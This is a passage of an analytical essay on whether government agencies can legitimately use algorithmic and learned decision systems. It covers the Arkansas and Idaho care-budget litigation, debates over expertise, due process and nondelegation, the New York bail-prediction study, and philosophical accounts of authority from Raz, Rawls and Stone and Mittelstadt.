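He and six other recipients then sued in state court. They said the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent, and argued that the department had adopted it without telling the public what was changing. In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen agreed and barred the department from using RUGs for anyone in the state until it adopted the rule properly. The department brought the algorithm back within days through an emergency rule, and Griffen held the department in contempt.

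Calo and Citron report the contempt finding but not its reversal. The state's Supreme Court reversed it in 2019 because the emergency rule had not violated the express terms of Griffen's order, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). By then the department had adopted a new rule and Griffen had lifted his ban, according to the Supreme Court of Arkansas' *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The new system also used an algorithm. According to the complaint in a later case, *Elder v. Putnam*, a nurse from a private company asks the questions, an algorithm determines eligibility from the answers, and the department then allocates services under an individual plan.

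The department was not entirely free to go back to relying on the nurses' discretion. In June 2018, a federal Medicaid official told Arkansas that his agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", Arkansas Online reported. The federal government paid about 70 per cent of the programme's costs. De Liban disputed the official's reading of the rules and said the official had been replying to a "slanted" letter from the state. But if the official was right, Arkansas gave up its nurses' discretion partly because another expert agency preferred a uniform tool. This complicates Calo and Citron's argument, because an agency can use its expertise to conclude that caseworkers should have less discretion.

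### Idaho builds its own tool

Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare built its own software to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) in K.W. v. Armstrong, the software started with a fixed sum, then added or subtracted an amount for each of a person's characteristics. One woman's budget began at $24,476.75, lost $3,190.68 for her age and gained $8,881.87 for her living situation, before further adjustments. Staff had used statistical software to build the tool from past records, so it was a learned system, though a very simple one. The state at first called the formula a trade secret. Associated Press (2016) reported that the state later offered to show the budget information to residents who promised to keep it confidential.

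The department began with 3,512 records, but so many contained errors or gaps that the software could use only 733. One record listed a participant's budget as $24 million. A programme manager estimated that about 15 per cent of participants might need more than the tool gave them. The department knew that it should recalculate the tool every year but did not, and it never checked how many budgets were too low. When people could still ask for a human review, reviewers raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered. Those who asked were probably not typical, but the department should still have investigated. The court held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, in violation of due process.

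Idaho agreed to replace it. In March 2025, the US District Court for the District of Idaho held the department in contempt because it had still not done so, almost three years after the deadline (*Memorandum Decision & Order*, 2025). The department had chosen a commercial assessment, but the publisher refused to release the user's manual to participants. When the court ruled for the participants, the publisher stopped working with Idaho and the department had to start again. The judge recognised that the department had made serious efforts but found that it had not taken every reasonable step.

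### Ignorance or automation

Calo and Citron present the two states as examples of one pattern, but the failures were different. In Arkansas, officials apparently did not understand the algorithm. In Idaho, a research analyst in the department understood the tool well enough to notice that one region was underrepresented in the data and to know that it needed regular recalculation. The department kept using the tool anyway. A manager testified that the department had always meant to test it but had received legal advice to stop during the lawsuit.

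An agency that builds its own tool is therefore still open to the argument unless someone who understands the tool can change or overrule it. Idaho's hearing officers had no authority to modify a budget. Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the participants, said that people hearing appeals would look at a result and say they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question it.

An agency that knew its system's error rates, tested it regularly and corrected it when it failed would have a good answer to most of Calo and Citron's criticisms. They accept that officials could become experts in their systems and that developers could leave room for discretion and updates. They are sceptical because of two decades of bad experience, but that is an objection to how agencies have automated so far.

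They also argue more broadly that a wholesale turn to automation could still displace expertise and discretion even if better design fully restored due process. This claim is harder to defend. Agencies restricted caseworkers' discretion with manuals long before they had computers, often so that similar people would get similar treatment. An agency uses its judgement when it writes or revises a manual, and it can do the same with a fitted rule that it understands, as the Danish property valuers did when they rejected methods they could not explain to homeowners. The agency does lose the caseworker's judgement about the person in front of her, which matters much more when it is deciding how long a bedridden woman will be alone than when it is valuing a house.

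Fries replied differently, telling The Verge that his algorithm was hard to understand but that this was no problem: "My washing machine isn't simple." People would have to trust that experts had worked out a good way to allocate care. On this view, the expertise has only moved from the nurses to the researchers who designed the groups. That may be true of the design, but his expertise didn't help Jacobs until a lawsuit made him look at her file. An agency that relies on outside experts also needs enough expertise of its own to know when to take their advice. Fries says that he advises agencies to phase in changes and let people adjust the results, and that Arkansas ignored him.

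It is also unclear how common such ignorance is. Calo and Citron acknowledge that litigation tends to reveal the worst systems, though it may also miss many bad ones. Their main examples come from state agencies, so they have to assume either that the justification for state agencies resembles the one for federal agencies or that federal automation is going the same way. They cite a survey of federal agencies in which 53 per cent of AI applications were built in-house. Given what happened in Idaho, that is only mildly reassuring, but it suggests that many agencies have some technical staff.

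Even if the factual claim is true of a particular agency, it supports a weaker conclusion than Calo and Citron sometimes suggest. Arkansas's ignorance about one algorithm is weak evidence about whether the same department can run its other programmes. Congress could not simply hire the vendor instead, because somebody would still have to choose the software, test it and notice when it failed, and legislators are no better at this than officials. The argument is a strong reason for an agency to stop using a system it does not understand, but a much weaker reason to take away the agency's powers, which Calo and Citron do not want to do. They think agencies turned to automation largely because legislatures underfunded them.

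The rulings in Arkansas and Idaho rested on notice, rulemaking procedure and due process, and De Liban drew on Citron's 2008 article when he drafted his complaint. The older argument has therefore been more useful in court. Other scholars reject the newer argument altogether, some because they think existing administrative law can handle learned systems and others because they deny that expertise gives anyone a right to rule.

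### Where agencies do not rest on expertise

The argument depends on an American worry that agencies are using power that belongs to Congress. Parliamentary systems have less reason to worry about this. In England, officials may use powers that Parliament gave to a minister because the minister answers to Parliament for what they do, as the Court of Appeal held in Carltona v Commissioners of Works (1943). A British department that does not understand its software may be acting unwisely, and perhaps unlawfully, but its lack of expertise does not by itself remove the basis of its authority.

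A version of the argument still applies where ministers answer to a parliament, because a minister can't properly account for a decision rule that nobody in the department understands. Software can then break the chain of accountability even when the statute is clear about who holds the power. For example, some Danish managers thought that the IT unit was responsible for their automated decisions. Hiring experts will not solve this problem unless they report to someone who can answer for the decision. Expertise also remains one practical reason for parliaments to delegate, since they, like Congress, can't assess thousands of disabled people themselves.

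### Technology that would strengthen an agency

Calo and Citron propose that agencies adopt a new tool only if it strengthens the qualities that justify giving them power. One of their examples is a system that police in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, developed with university researchers to identify officers at risk of misconduct. They report that it predicted problems more accurately, helped the department target its interventions and reduced misconduct. They also mention machine translation for people who would otherwise wait for a court interpreter, and software that predicts whether chemicals are toxic.

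In 1959, the political economist Charles Lindblom argued that officials cannot compare every possible policy and its effects, so they "muddle through", trying one limited change at a time and correcting it when it goes wrong. Calo and Citron's most developed idea is that computer models could now let officials explore the likely effects of a general policy before they try it on anyone. Officials would still need to know the field and would still decide whether to act. Calo and Citron suggest a central body of modelling experts might help agencies that lack their own.

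Calo and Citron recognise that officials might put too much trust in an elaborate policy model. The computer game SimCity, for example, influenced urban planning even though it had built-in assumptions that growth is always good and that government intervention usually backfires. They also admit that it is hard to draw a line between harmful automation and useful tools.

Their own examples show how hard the proposal is to apply. The police system scores people for risk, much as Rotterdam's did, and could wrongly flag a good officer. Arkansas could have argued that RUGs would make its decisions more consistent, and consistency is one thing people want from an expert agency. Applying the proposal would require looking at what officials can do with a tool once they have it. A police supervisor gains something if she understands why an officer has a high score and can decide that it is mistaken,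 but not if she must discipline whoever is at the top of the list.

### The argument since 2021

A later paper, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites Calo and Citron for the view that, without procedural repair, automation may erode the grounds on which citizens accept an agency's authority. This somewhat different version of their argument is partly a claim about descriptive legitimacy, and it brings back procedural repair, which they had called insufficient. The proposed remedies include short letters of reasons, public rulebooks with records of every change, and an impartial second look at decisions. These would have helped Jacobs challenge the cut in her hours, but the department would still have had no one who could find the vendor's mistake.

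Agencies need staff for that, and the US government has been cutting staff while adopting more AI. The federal workforce shrank in 2025, and that March the General Services Administration closed 18F, an in-house team that helped other agencies build and buy software. Over the same year, the number of AI uses in the official federal inventory roughly doubled. These facts do not prove that any particular agency has lost control of its systems, and some may have kept or hired the people they need. But an agency that loses its data specialists can keep running a model for years, as Idaho did, without anyone checking whether it still works.

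## The view that learned systems can satisfy administrative law and outdo officials

The federal court in Idaho rejected a bad care-budget formula under due process law, without any special doctrine for algorithms. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and the researcher David Lehr think existing American law can usually handle algorithms in this way. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), they argue that federal agencies can lawfully use learned systems, even to make some decisions without an official, if they do so responsibly. Coglianese adds in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021) that such systems may serve the purposes of administrative law better than officials do.

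Coglianese and Lehr have two kinds of use in mind. In the simpler one, a system decides individual cases, for example by granting disability benefits to anyone whose score passes a threshold. In the more ambitious one, officials draft several versions of a rule, software simulates how firms would respond to each, and the agency adopts the version that best meets a goal it has set. Coglianese and Lehr do not expect software to settle the most important policy questions, which they think involve too much uncertainty and too many value judgements to put into a formula.

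### Whether American law allows it

Calo and Citron's worry that agencies are giving away their power resembles a concern in constitutional law. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may give an agency rule-making power only with an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and courts strongly disapprove of giving such power to private parties. Coglianese and Lehr reply that courts have accepted principles as loose as "the public interest", so a goal precise enough to program should pass easily. They argue that courts distrust private parties for having their own interests, whereas an algorithm is designed to optimize the goal that officials specify. Officials can also reject its output or switch it off.

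Coglianese and Lehr compare a learned system to a thermometer, which food inspectors can rely on without giving up any authority. They also cite a case in which a court let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) use a private company's measurements of radio markets, because the commission still decided which station mergers served the public interest. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), where a private company made financial projections but the commission had final authority.

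The thermometer comparison is limited. Anyone can check one thermometer against another, but two well-built fraud scores can disagree because one predicts mistakes and the other predicts recovered money, and no instrument can show which of them the agency should have wanted.

On due process, Coglianese and Lehr rely on Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), in which the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the cost to the government. A learned system leaves the private interest unchanged and may reduce the risk of error and the cost. Courts have accepted error rates of 3.3 and 4.4 per cent and objected to rates of 50 per cent or more. Between those levels, the case law is inconsistent. One court called a rate of 18.96 per cent "slight", while a dissenting Supreme Court justice treated 11.67 per cent as high.

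Most of these figures are reversal rates, the share of decisions overturned on appeal, and they miss people who were wronged but never appealed. Coglianese and Lehr suggest that an agency could wait after a prediction before taking away any benefits, so that people can ask for a hearing and the agency can see how often the system is wrong. The agency would still have to choose the right error rate to measure. In the housing-benefit example, the low threshold gave a respectable overall error rate even though most of the people it flagged had been paid correctly.

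Coglianese and Lehr make two concessions that matter for welfare agencies. First, Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), which requires an oral hearing before a state ends someone's welfare benefits, may still rule out automatic terminations. Second, claimants have a right to challenge the evidence against them, but few claimants or their lawyers could find a flaw in a statistical model. Coglianese and Lehr propose that neutral statisticians examine such systems, or that agencies open the design to expert review and public comment before using the system.

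Coglianese and Lehr's answer on discrimination is more doubtful. Under the Fifth Amendment, a federal agency violates equal protection only if it intends to discriminate, and a disproportionate effect on one group is not enough. Courts look much harder at decisions that classify people by race, and a model that uses race as an input might seem to do that. Coglianese and Lehr reply that the effect of race in such a model depends on the other inputs, so the model does not give everyone of one race the same bonus or penalty. Leaving race out can also hurt a minority, since a single rule fitted to everyone will mostly fit the majority.

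In 2023, however, the Supreme Court struck down university admissions policies that considered race as one factor among many in an individual assessment, which makes this prediction riskier than it was in 2017. Coglianese and Lehr also expect that courts will seldom infer a bad motive from a system whose workings are hard to interpret, which may reassure an agency's lawyers but does not help the people affected. They do urge agencies to reduce unequal effects even where the Constitution does not require it. Their argument may not carry over to other countries. British equality law, for example, can forbid a practice that disadvantages one group, regardless of intent, unless the agency can justify it.

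The last objection is that agencies must explain their decisions, while a learned system rarely shows that one thing causes another. In a short summary of their case, *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* (2017), Coglianese and Lehr answer that an agency can justify a decision by showing that it serves a well-constructed goal. The agency would disclose the goal, the kind of data it used and evidence that the system works, and courts usually defer to agencies on technical questions. Loper Bright did not end that deference, because it concerned the meaning of statutes. But agencies may withhold trade secrets and some law-enforcement information, so the public might learn why an agency used a system without fully learning how it works. Such an explanation would have told Imane in Rotterdam that the city's model was built to find fraud and had passed its tests, but not why it ranked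 her as high risk.

### A more faithful agent

Much of administrative law exists because officials might not do what the legislature wanted. When an agency runs a national programme through thousands of people, some may cut corners, pursue their own interests or grow too close to the firms they regulate. Coglianese argues that a learned system avoids these problems once it is running, because it applies its designers' goal in every case. The designers have to state that goal as an objective function, a formula for what the system should maximise or minimise. Coglianese thinks this need for precision could push legislatures to write clearer statutes.

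This works well if the statute contains the goal. Suppose a statute tells the invented housing-benefit agency to "prevent overpayments while treating recipients fairly". The agency might program its system to minimise this sum:

people wrongly flagged + w × overpayments missed

Which threshold is better depends on the weight w, as in the earlier example. The statute doesn't specify w, so somebody at the agency has to choose it. The system will then apply that choice exactly, whether or not it is what the legislature wanted.

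The programmed goal also supports the nondelegation argument less than Coglianese and Lehr's summary suggests. In Whitman v. American Trucking Associations (2001), the Supreme Court said that an agency cannot make an unconstitutionally vague statute valid by adopting a narrower reading of it. By the same logic, an agency's formula could not supply the principle that Congress left out. Coglianese and Lehr's argument is stronger when Congress itself authorises the system and sets its goal. In practice this may seldom matter, since courts reject nearly all nondelegation challenges.

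Coglianese and Lehr warn that a junior analyst may choose a system's settings without realising how far the effects reach, while the senior officials who answer to the public do not understand what the analyst has done. They also ask who should have the power to express a moral judgement as a ratio between two kinds of error, and whether the agency should involve the public. These questions are hard to treat as only matters of good practice, because the claim that the system is a faithful agent depends on the answers.

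Language models make the claim harder to defend. In 2017, Coglianese and Lehr could say that algorithms could not write rules from scratch, so officials would have to draft the options. Language models can now draft the options too. Their developers trained them towards goals the developers chose, and an official who writes a prompt does not replace those goals with a formula from the statute.

### The official as she is

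A flawed system may still be better than the person it replaces. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, say that agencies are choosing between human algorithms and digital ones, and should ask which works better. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, they point to well-documented errors in human judgement and group decisions, some of which have contributed to tragedies. Officials get tired, and some are prejudiced. An agency that compares its software with an ideal official will reject tools that would have helped people.

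Judges who decide disability benefit claims for the US Social Security Administration can differ widely in how often they grant them. Coglianese cites a 2011 study of the fifteen most active judges in one office. One judge granted fewer than 10 per cent of claims and another more than 90 per cent. Three granted no more than 30 per cent, and three others more than 70 per cent. Unless these judges received very different cases, a claimant's chances depended heavily on which judge heard the claim.

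The study does not establish the right grant rate, however, and a learned system would have trouble determining it. A system fitted to past awards would roughly reproduce the average judge's decisions. Outcomes would no longer depend on which judge hears a case, but any mistake that most judges share would remain. Coglianese mentions other studies suggesting that some black applicants do worse than white ones, and a model fitted to those awards could learn that pattern too.

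Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, distinguishes bias, which is error that tends in one direction, from noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same. In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), he argues that algorithms can eliminate noise and may also reduce bias, since they do not use the mental shortcuts that cause people to make mistakes. He accepts that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination if their inputs, or the outcomes they predict, result from discrimination.

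A standard result in statistics shows what removing noise is worth:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average mistake and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose a disabled woman needs 40 hours of care a week, and five nurses would give her 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 hours. Their average is right, so the bias is zero, but the average squared error is 50. Software that always gave her 35 hours would halve this to 25. Software that always gave her 30 would double it to 100, despite being consistent. Removing noise therefore helps only if the software does not add too much bias, and an agency cannot check this without an independent way to tell how many hours people need.

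### The bail study

The best-known evidence for the argument that learned systems can outdo officials comes from American courts. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to jail the defendant until trial or release him. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that in New York City this decision depends on whether the defendant is likely to miss his court date. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) fitted an algorithm to records of such cases from 2008 to 2013 and compared its choices with the judges'.

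In one simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same share of defendants, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. "Crime" in the main New York results meant missing a court date. The potential gains were larger for the strictest judges. According to the Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), they could have kept the same reduction in crime while jailing 48.2 per cent as many people if they had jailed only the riskiest defendants. The article attributes much of the judges' trouble to "Current Offense Bias", the tendency to give too much weight to the current charge. In the working-paper version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) also trained a model to predict judges' decisions, and concluded that judges often treat irrelevant details as informative.

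Comparing the algorithm with judges is difficult because we can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge jails a man because he threatened a witness in the courtroom, and the data do not record the threat. In the data, he resembles other defendants whom judges released and who returned for trial. The algorithm would release him and appear to have corrected the judge's mistake.

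Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by using the differences between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases more or less at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a strict one releases 80. Of the lenient judge's 90, 18 miss their court dates. The algorithm picks the 10 of those 90 that it rates as riskiest, and 6 of them are among the 18. If the lenient judge had jailed those 10 as well, she would have released 80 people, 12 of whom missed court. If 15 of the strict judge's 80 missed court, the algorithm has done better with the same number of people in jail. The comparison is fair because it uses only defendants whose behaviour is on record. But it can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jail, so a simulation of replacing every judge needs further assumptions.

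Missing outcomes can also make an algorithm unfair. A sophisticated model fitted to New York City bail data discriminated against black defendants even though race was not an input. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used the near-random assignment of judges to correct for the missing outcomes. They report that their new algorithms eliminated this discrimination and predicted more accurately. This supports Sunstein's hope that well-built algorithms can reduce discrimination, though an agency would need to know about the problem and have the data to correct it.

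Bail is an unusually good test case because there are a great many decisions, the outcome is clear, and the way cases are assigned helps researchers make comparisons. Few benefits agencies have all of these advantages. The study is now out of date as a measure of what machines can do, and a newer model might well predict better. But no model can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so a comparison with judges would face the same difficulty today.

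The study also compares judges working alone with an algorithm working alone. An agency might instead give its officials better guidance, have two of them read difficult cases, or use a simple written rule. Coglianese and Lai's choice between human and digital algorithms leaves out these ways of improving officials' decisions. How officials behave when software gives them a score is a separate question.

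### One error for everyone

A strict judge harms the claimants assigned to her, but an error in a shared system affects every claimant of the same type, as the vendor's mistakes did in Arkansas. A claimant turned down by one official may also do better with another if she reapplies, while an unchanged system will give the same answer to the same facts.

The same consistency makes an error easier to correct. Once Arkansas knew about the mistake with cerebral palsy, it could in principle fix the code and recalculate everyone's hours. Correcting a prejudice shared by hundreds of nurses would be much harder. An agency that regularly looks for errors might therefore prefer the system, but one that waits for complaints may do more harm by using it than its officials would have done.

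The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023) reports that Sunstein would use ordinary cost-benefit tests to decide where algorithms are worthwhile. He expects public approval to grow if the algorithms perform well. A cost-benefit test should count both the average error rate and the chance that a mistake will affect thousands of people before anyone notices.

### Better results as a service to democracy

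Another defence of algorithms is that they can strengthen democracy by showing voters what a policy would do. Populist politicians tend to treat the will of the majority as the only source of legitimate power. This leaves out output legitimacy, which comes from a government's results, including the protection of people's rights.

If a government wanted to expel more asylum seekers, a model could estimate how many of those expelled under the proposed criteria would face torture, and parliament could debate the figure before anyone was deported. This defence of algorithmic decisions holds only if citizens can understand the issues, parliament controls which decisions go to algorithms, and both parliament and the people affected can challenge the results.

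The example is attractive partly because the model informs a public decision instead of making one. But the model would be hard to build, because nobody has a complete record of what happened to people after their expulsion. Developers might fit it to past asylum decisions instead. It would then predict what officials would decide, which could be very different from predicting who would be tortured. There is also no guarantee that parliament would be asked to authorise the model's use. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has said that an existing legal power can cover the choice to use automated decisions, even without specific authorisation. If parliament exercised the control that this defence requires, much of the gain in legitimacy would come from its involvement and not from the algorithm.

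### Empathy

Coglianese acknowledges that an automated agency might be more accurate and fairer than today's agencies and still treat people coldly. The test in Mathews v. Eldridge does not address this problem, because it considers errors and costs but gives almost no weight to whether anyone listened. People care about being heard, and research on procedural justice shows that how they are treated affects whether they regard a decision as legitimate.

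He proposes a right to human empathy, with extra help and a chance to be heard when the stakes are high. He does not want courts to create a right to a human decision, since that would preserve human error and prejudice for the sake of human contact. Automation might even free staff to provide that empathy. According to one study he cites, US federal employees spend only 2 per cent of their time communicating with people outside their agencies.

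An agency could also use the savings to employ fewer people. And a sympathetic listener can offer only limited help if she has no power to change the result. Idaho's hearing officers had no authority to modify a budget, no matter how kind they were. Someone who has lost care she needs presumably wants the listener to do something about it.

### What "responsible" has to mean

Nearly every part of the optimistic case depends on responsible use. For Coglianese, this means that an agency trains, audits and validates its system, keeps it in line with the statute and shows that it improves on current practice. He suggests running the system alongside officials on randomly selected cases before it replaces them, and having a panel of experts study the cases where the system and officials disagree. Idaho's tool would have failed this demanding test.

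The argument risks becoming circular, because a system that is accurate, well tested and faithful to the statute will probably satisfy a body of law that requires those qualities. It is harder to explain what would make an agency meet that standard. Coglianese and Lehr rely partly on courts, but they also expect courts to defer to agencies on technical matters, which would protect careless agencies too.

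Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, offers conditions that outsiders could check more easily. He asks whether the people who govern AI should delegate some of that work to AI systems, and looks for lessons in how American law controls expert agencies. A legislature delegates to an agency that knows more than it does and may come to have different goals. An official who relies on a learned system is in a similar position.

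Caputo's conditions would require an agency to delegate for a specific and limited purpose, and to reserve some especially serious decisions for people. The system would have to consider the whole record and give the real reasons for its decisions, not justifications made up afterwards. People affected by a decision would have a say. For technical questions such as where to set a risk threshold, an AI system might do the research and propose an answer, and an accountable person would decide whether to accept it.

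These conditions let a court or a legislator check, without understanding the model, whether an agency stated a purpose, consulted anyone and named the person who approved the threshold. Caputo presents them as preliminary, and they do not guarantee good decisions. Naming the person responsible matters most where the analogy between models and agencies does not hold. Congress can question the head of an agency or cut its budget, but neither would affect a model, so an official has to answer for what the model does.

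## The view that neither good results nor public approval confers authority

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that accuracy, fairness, expertise and public support, however great, do not give anyone a right to decide for other people. On this point they disagree with both Calo and Citron, who fear that learned systems leave agencies with too little expertise, and Coglianese, who expects such systems to make agencies more accurate and consistent. Both positions treat the quality of an agency's decisions as a large part of what entitles it to make them.

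Suppose you are a careful investor with a friend who spends impulsively and likes risky investments. Although you care about her and would manage her money better than she does, you are not entitled to take over her bank account.

### Who, how and what

Stone and Mittelstadt borrow a distinction from the philosopher Seth Lazar, who separates three questions about power: who holds it, how they use it and what they use it for. If a magistrate sets your bail, you can ask whether he followed a fair procedure and whether he was trying to protect the public. You can also ask why he gets to decide this. Someone who was not appointed lacks that authority, even if he is wiser than the magistrate.

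In the invented housing-benefit agency, the error rates and the letters to recipients concern how the agency uses its power, while preventing overpayments is the purpose it uses it for. A recipient could be satisfied on both points and still ask why a data team gets to choose the threshold that decides whether she is investigated. Stone and Mittelstadt say that most writing on automated decisions, including work by Calo and Citron and by Wang and colleagues, leaves this question largely unanswered. They acknowledge that Wang and colleagues treat accuracy and fairness as necessary but not sufficient for legitimacy. But they worry that listing such conditions encourages people to think any system that meets them is legitimate.

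On this view, results can still matter. South Africa's apartheid government had no right to rule, but it was right to enforce the law against murder. Poor conduct can also take authority away. If a legislature gives an agency a power on the condition that it acts fairly, the agency exceeds that power when it acts unfairly.

Given that concession, part of Calo and Citron's argument still holds. If Congress delegates a power to an agency because of its expertise, keeping that expertise may be a condition of the grant. An agency that loses its expertise could therefore exceed its mandate, even though expertise alone would never have given it one.

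The example of the friend is also an imperfect comparison for an agency. Your friend can manage her own money, badly or well, but somebody has to decide which of 10,000 benefit payments to check, and the recipients cannot each decide that for themselves.

### Whether better results can ground authority

Some philosophers think that good results can confer authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out the best-known account, Joseph Raz's "normal justification thesis". According to Raz, one person normally has authority over another if the other would do better at what she already has reason to do by accepting that person's directives than by working it out for herself.

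A benefit recipient, for example, has reason to claim exactly what the law allows her. The rules are complicated, so she will probably get closer to the right amount by accepting the agency's calculation than by doing her own. On Raz's view, that gives the agency authority over her on this question, and she should let its figure replace her own estimate instead of treating it as one more opinion to weigh. A learned system that made the calculation more accurate would seem to strengthen the agency's authority.

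Raz also answers the example of the friend by adding the condition that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. People reasonably want to run their own finances, even if they do it badly, but few feel the same about calculating their own housing benefit.

A. John Simmons, who thinks that only consent can give a state authority, imagines a country that annexes part of another against the will of the people there and then governs them well. Most of us would deny that governing well gave the country a right to rule them. Those who think good results confer authority can reply that real annexations are nearly always violent and unjust, and that this affects our reaction to the imaginary one.

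The reply is less convincing if we replace the country with a software company. Suppose the company gained control of a city's benefit payments overnight, paid everyone correctly and hurt nobody. People would still want to know who had asked it to. And if two companies could do the job equally well, we could not tell from their results which was entitled to do it.

Raz's account also gives a fraud score only limited authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes authorities on what to believe from authorities on what to do. A doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe that you are ill, but it does not oblige you to have an operation. Similarly, a good fraud score is a reason for an official to believe that a payment may be wrong. Any duty the recipient has to show the official her bank statements must come from another source, usually a statute.

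Instrumentalists such as Raz are right that refusing better decisions has a drawback. Stone and Mittelstadt say that legitimate power may simply require some inefficiency, but the people harmed may be claimants whom a worse process wrongly turns down. Once a legislature has settled who may decide, it has good reason to consider results when it chooses how those decisions are made.

### Consent, public reason and democratic authorisation

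If results do not determine who has the authority to decide, something else must. Stone and Mittelstadt test three possible sources of that authority and expect different systems to need different ones.

The first is consent, which has to be informed and voluntary. People often do not know that a system is scoring them, as in Rotterdam, so they cannot consent to it. Even with a full explanation, many people could not follow how a complex model works. They also rarely have a choice. A defendant, for example, cannot choose a court that does not use risk scores.

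The argument that people tacitly accept an agency's methods when they apply for a benefit is least convincing for the people welfare agencies score, because poorer people generally have fewer alternatives. David Hume answered a similar argument about states in the eighteenth century. He compared the citizen to a man who was carried onto a ship against his will and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying on board does not mean he accepts the captain's authority. Defenders of tacit consent point out that people do bind themselves to avoid terrible outcomes, as when they buy health insurance. But insurance buyers can usually compare policies, while someone who cannot pay her rent has only one housing-benefit office to go to.

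Requiring consent can also be too strict. If every recipient had to agree before the agency could check her claim, recipients who were cheating would refuse. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can work for low-stakes systems, where people can reasonably do without the service.

Public reason, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, requires the powerful to justify themselves with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook, even if not everyone does accept them. Reuben Binns proposed in 2018 that this could give common ground to people who dispute an algorithm's decision and those responsible for it. A benefits agency could justify checking claims by saying that public money should go to those entitled to it, but not by appealing to a religious view that poverty is a punishment for sin.

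Rawls designed public reason for fundamental questions, such as which basic rights a constitution should protect, but the choices inside a learned system are much more detailed. In the housing-benefit example, reasonable citizens could accept all the same public reasons and still disagree about which threshold is better. Stone and Mittelstadt allow for exceptions, such as systems important enough to form part of society's basic structure, or systems that affect a fairly uniform group, like the members of one profession. Public reason can also still rule options out, which is closer to what Binns proposed. It could exclude a threshold that a manager chose to help a friend's company, even if it cannot settle which of the two honest options is better.

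Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation. On this account, power is a problem because it lets some people decide for others and so makes them unequal. Democracy reduces the problem by giving everyone equal influence over collective decisions, though it does not necessarily make those decisions better.

Millions of people cannot vote on every piece of software, so representatives would have to decide for them. Following the philosopher Niko Kolodny, Stone and Mittelstadt say that citizens must be able to choose their representatives, know what policies they plan and contest what they do. The representatives do not need to be engineers. Legislatures already authorise companies to sell insurance, and limit how they may do so, without setting anyone's premium. Rich and well-connected people have more influence than others in every real democracy, but Stone and Mittelstadt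 argue that legitimacy comes in degrees and that an imperfect process can still confer some.

Legislators can set general limits and leave technical details to experts only if they know which details are technical. The threshold for investigating someone looks technical, but it determines how many innocent people the agency investigates. If legislators leave the threshold to the data team, they may not have authorised the choice that matters most to recipients, but a threshold written into the statute will be out of date as soon as the team retrains the model.

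A legislature could instead limit the consequences, for example by allowing the agency to flag no more than two correctly paid people for each overpayment it finds. The low threshold would be unlawful because it produces about 2.4 such flags per overpayment, while the high one produces about 0.8. The data team could then change the model as often as it liked, and anyone with the agency's figures could check whether it had stayed within the limit.

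### Whether a learned system needs new authority

Legislatures have already given agencies powers, and Stone and Mittelstadt assume that a power that is already legitimate needs no further justification. So perhaps an agency that buys a learned system is only using an old power with a new tool. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich took roughly this position in 2023. Stone and Mittelstadt report him as arguing that AI creates no new need for legitimation because governments use it in systems that are already coercive, or because it does not make coercion more pervasive.

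Stone and Mittelstadt reply that legitimacy concerns the relation between those who hold a power and those subject to it, not the amount of coercion. That relation changes if either the parties or the power changes. When courts adopted COMPAS, its developer Northpointe gained influence over who stays in jail, which had belonged to the state. The judges' own power also changed, because they could now rely on a risk assessment that was hard to understand. In Stone and Mittelstadt's view, either change creates a new relation that somebody has to justify.

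How convincing this is depends on the case. Suppose the law lets the housing-benefit agency check any claim it likes, and its own staff build a score to help them choose which claims to check. The parties are the same and the power has hardly changed, so Himmelreich seems right. But if a vendor decides what the score predicts, someone no legislature authorised has made a choice that affects every recipient. And if the agency begins to stop payments automatically whenever a score is high, it gains a much more dangerous power, even if it wrote all the software itself.

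Stone and Mittelstadt say that a "substantially different" way of deciding can also create a new relation. The word "substantially" is important because without it, an agency would need new authority to replace its paper forms. They apply the idea quite broadly, suggesting that a trial of GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot built on ChatGPT, gave OpenAI a worrying and perhaps illegitimate power over how citizens deal with the state. A chatbot that answers questions has some influence over people, but much less than a system that decides whether they go to jail.

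Himmelreich and his critics disagree less about remedies. Stone and Mittelstadt support his suggestion that existing legislatures and regulators, rather than new democratic bodies created for AI, should control these systems.

### Whether people must be able to see the reasons

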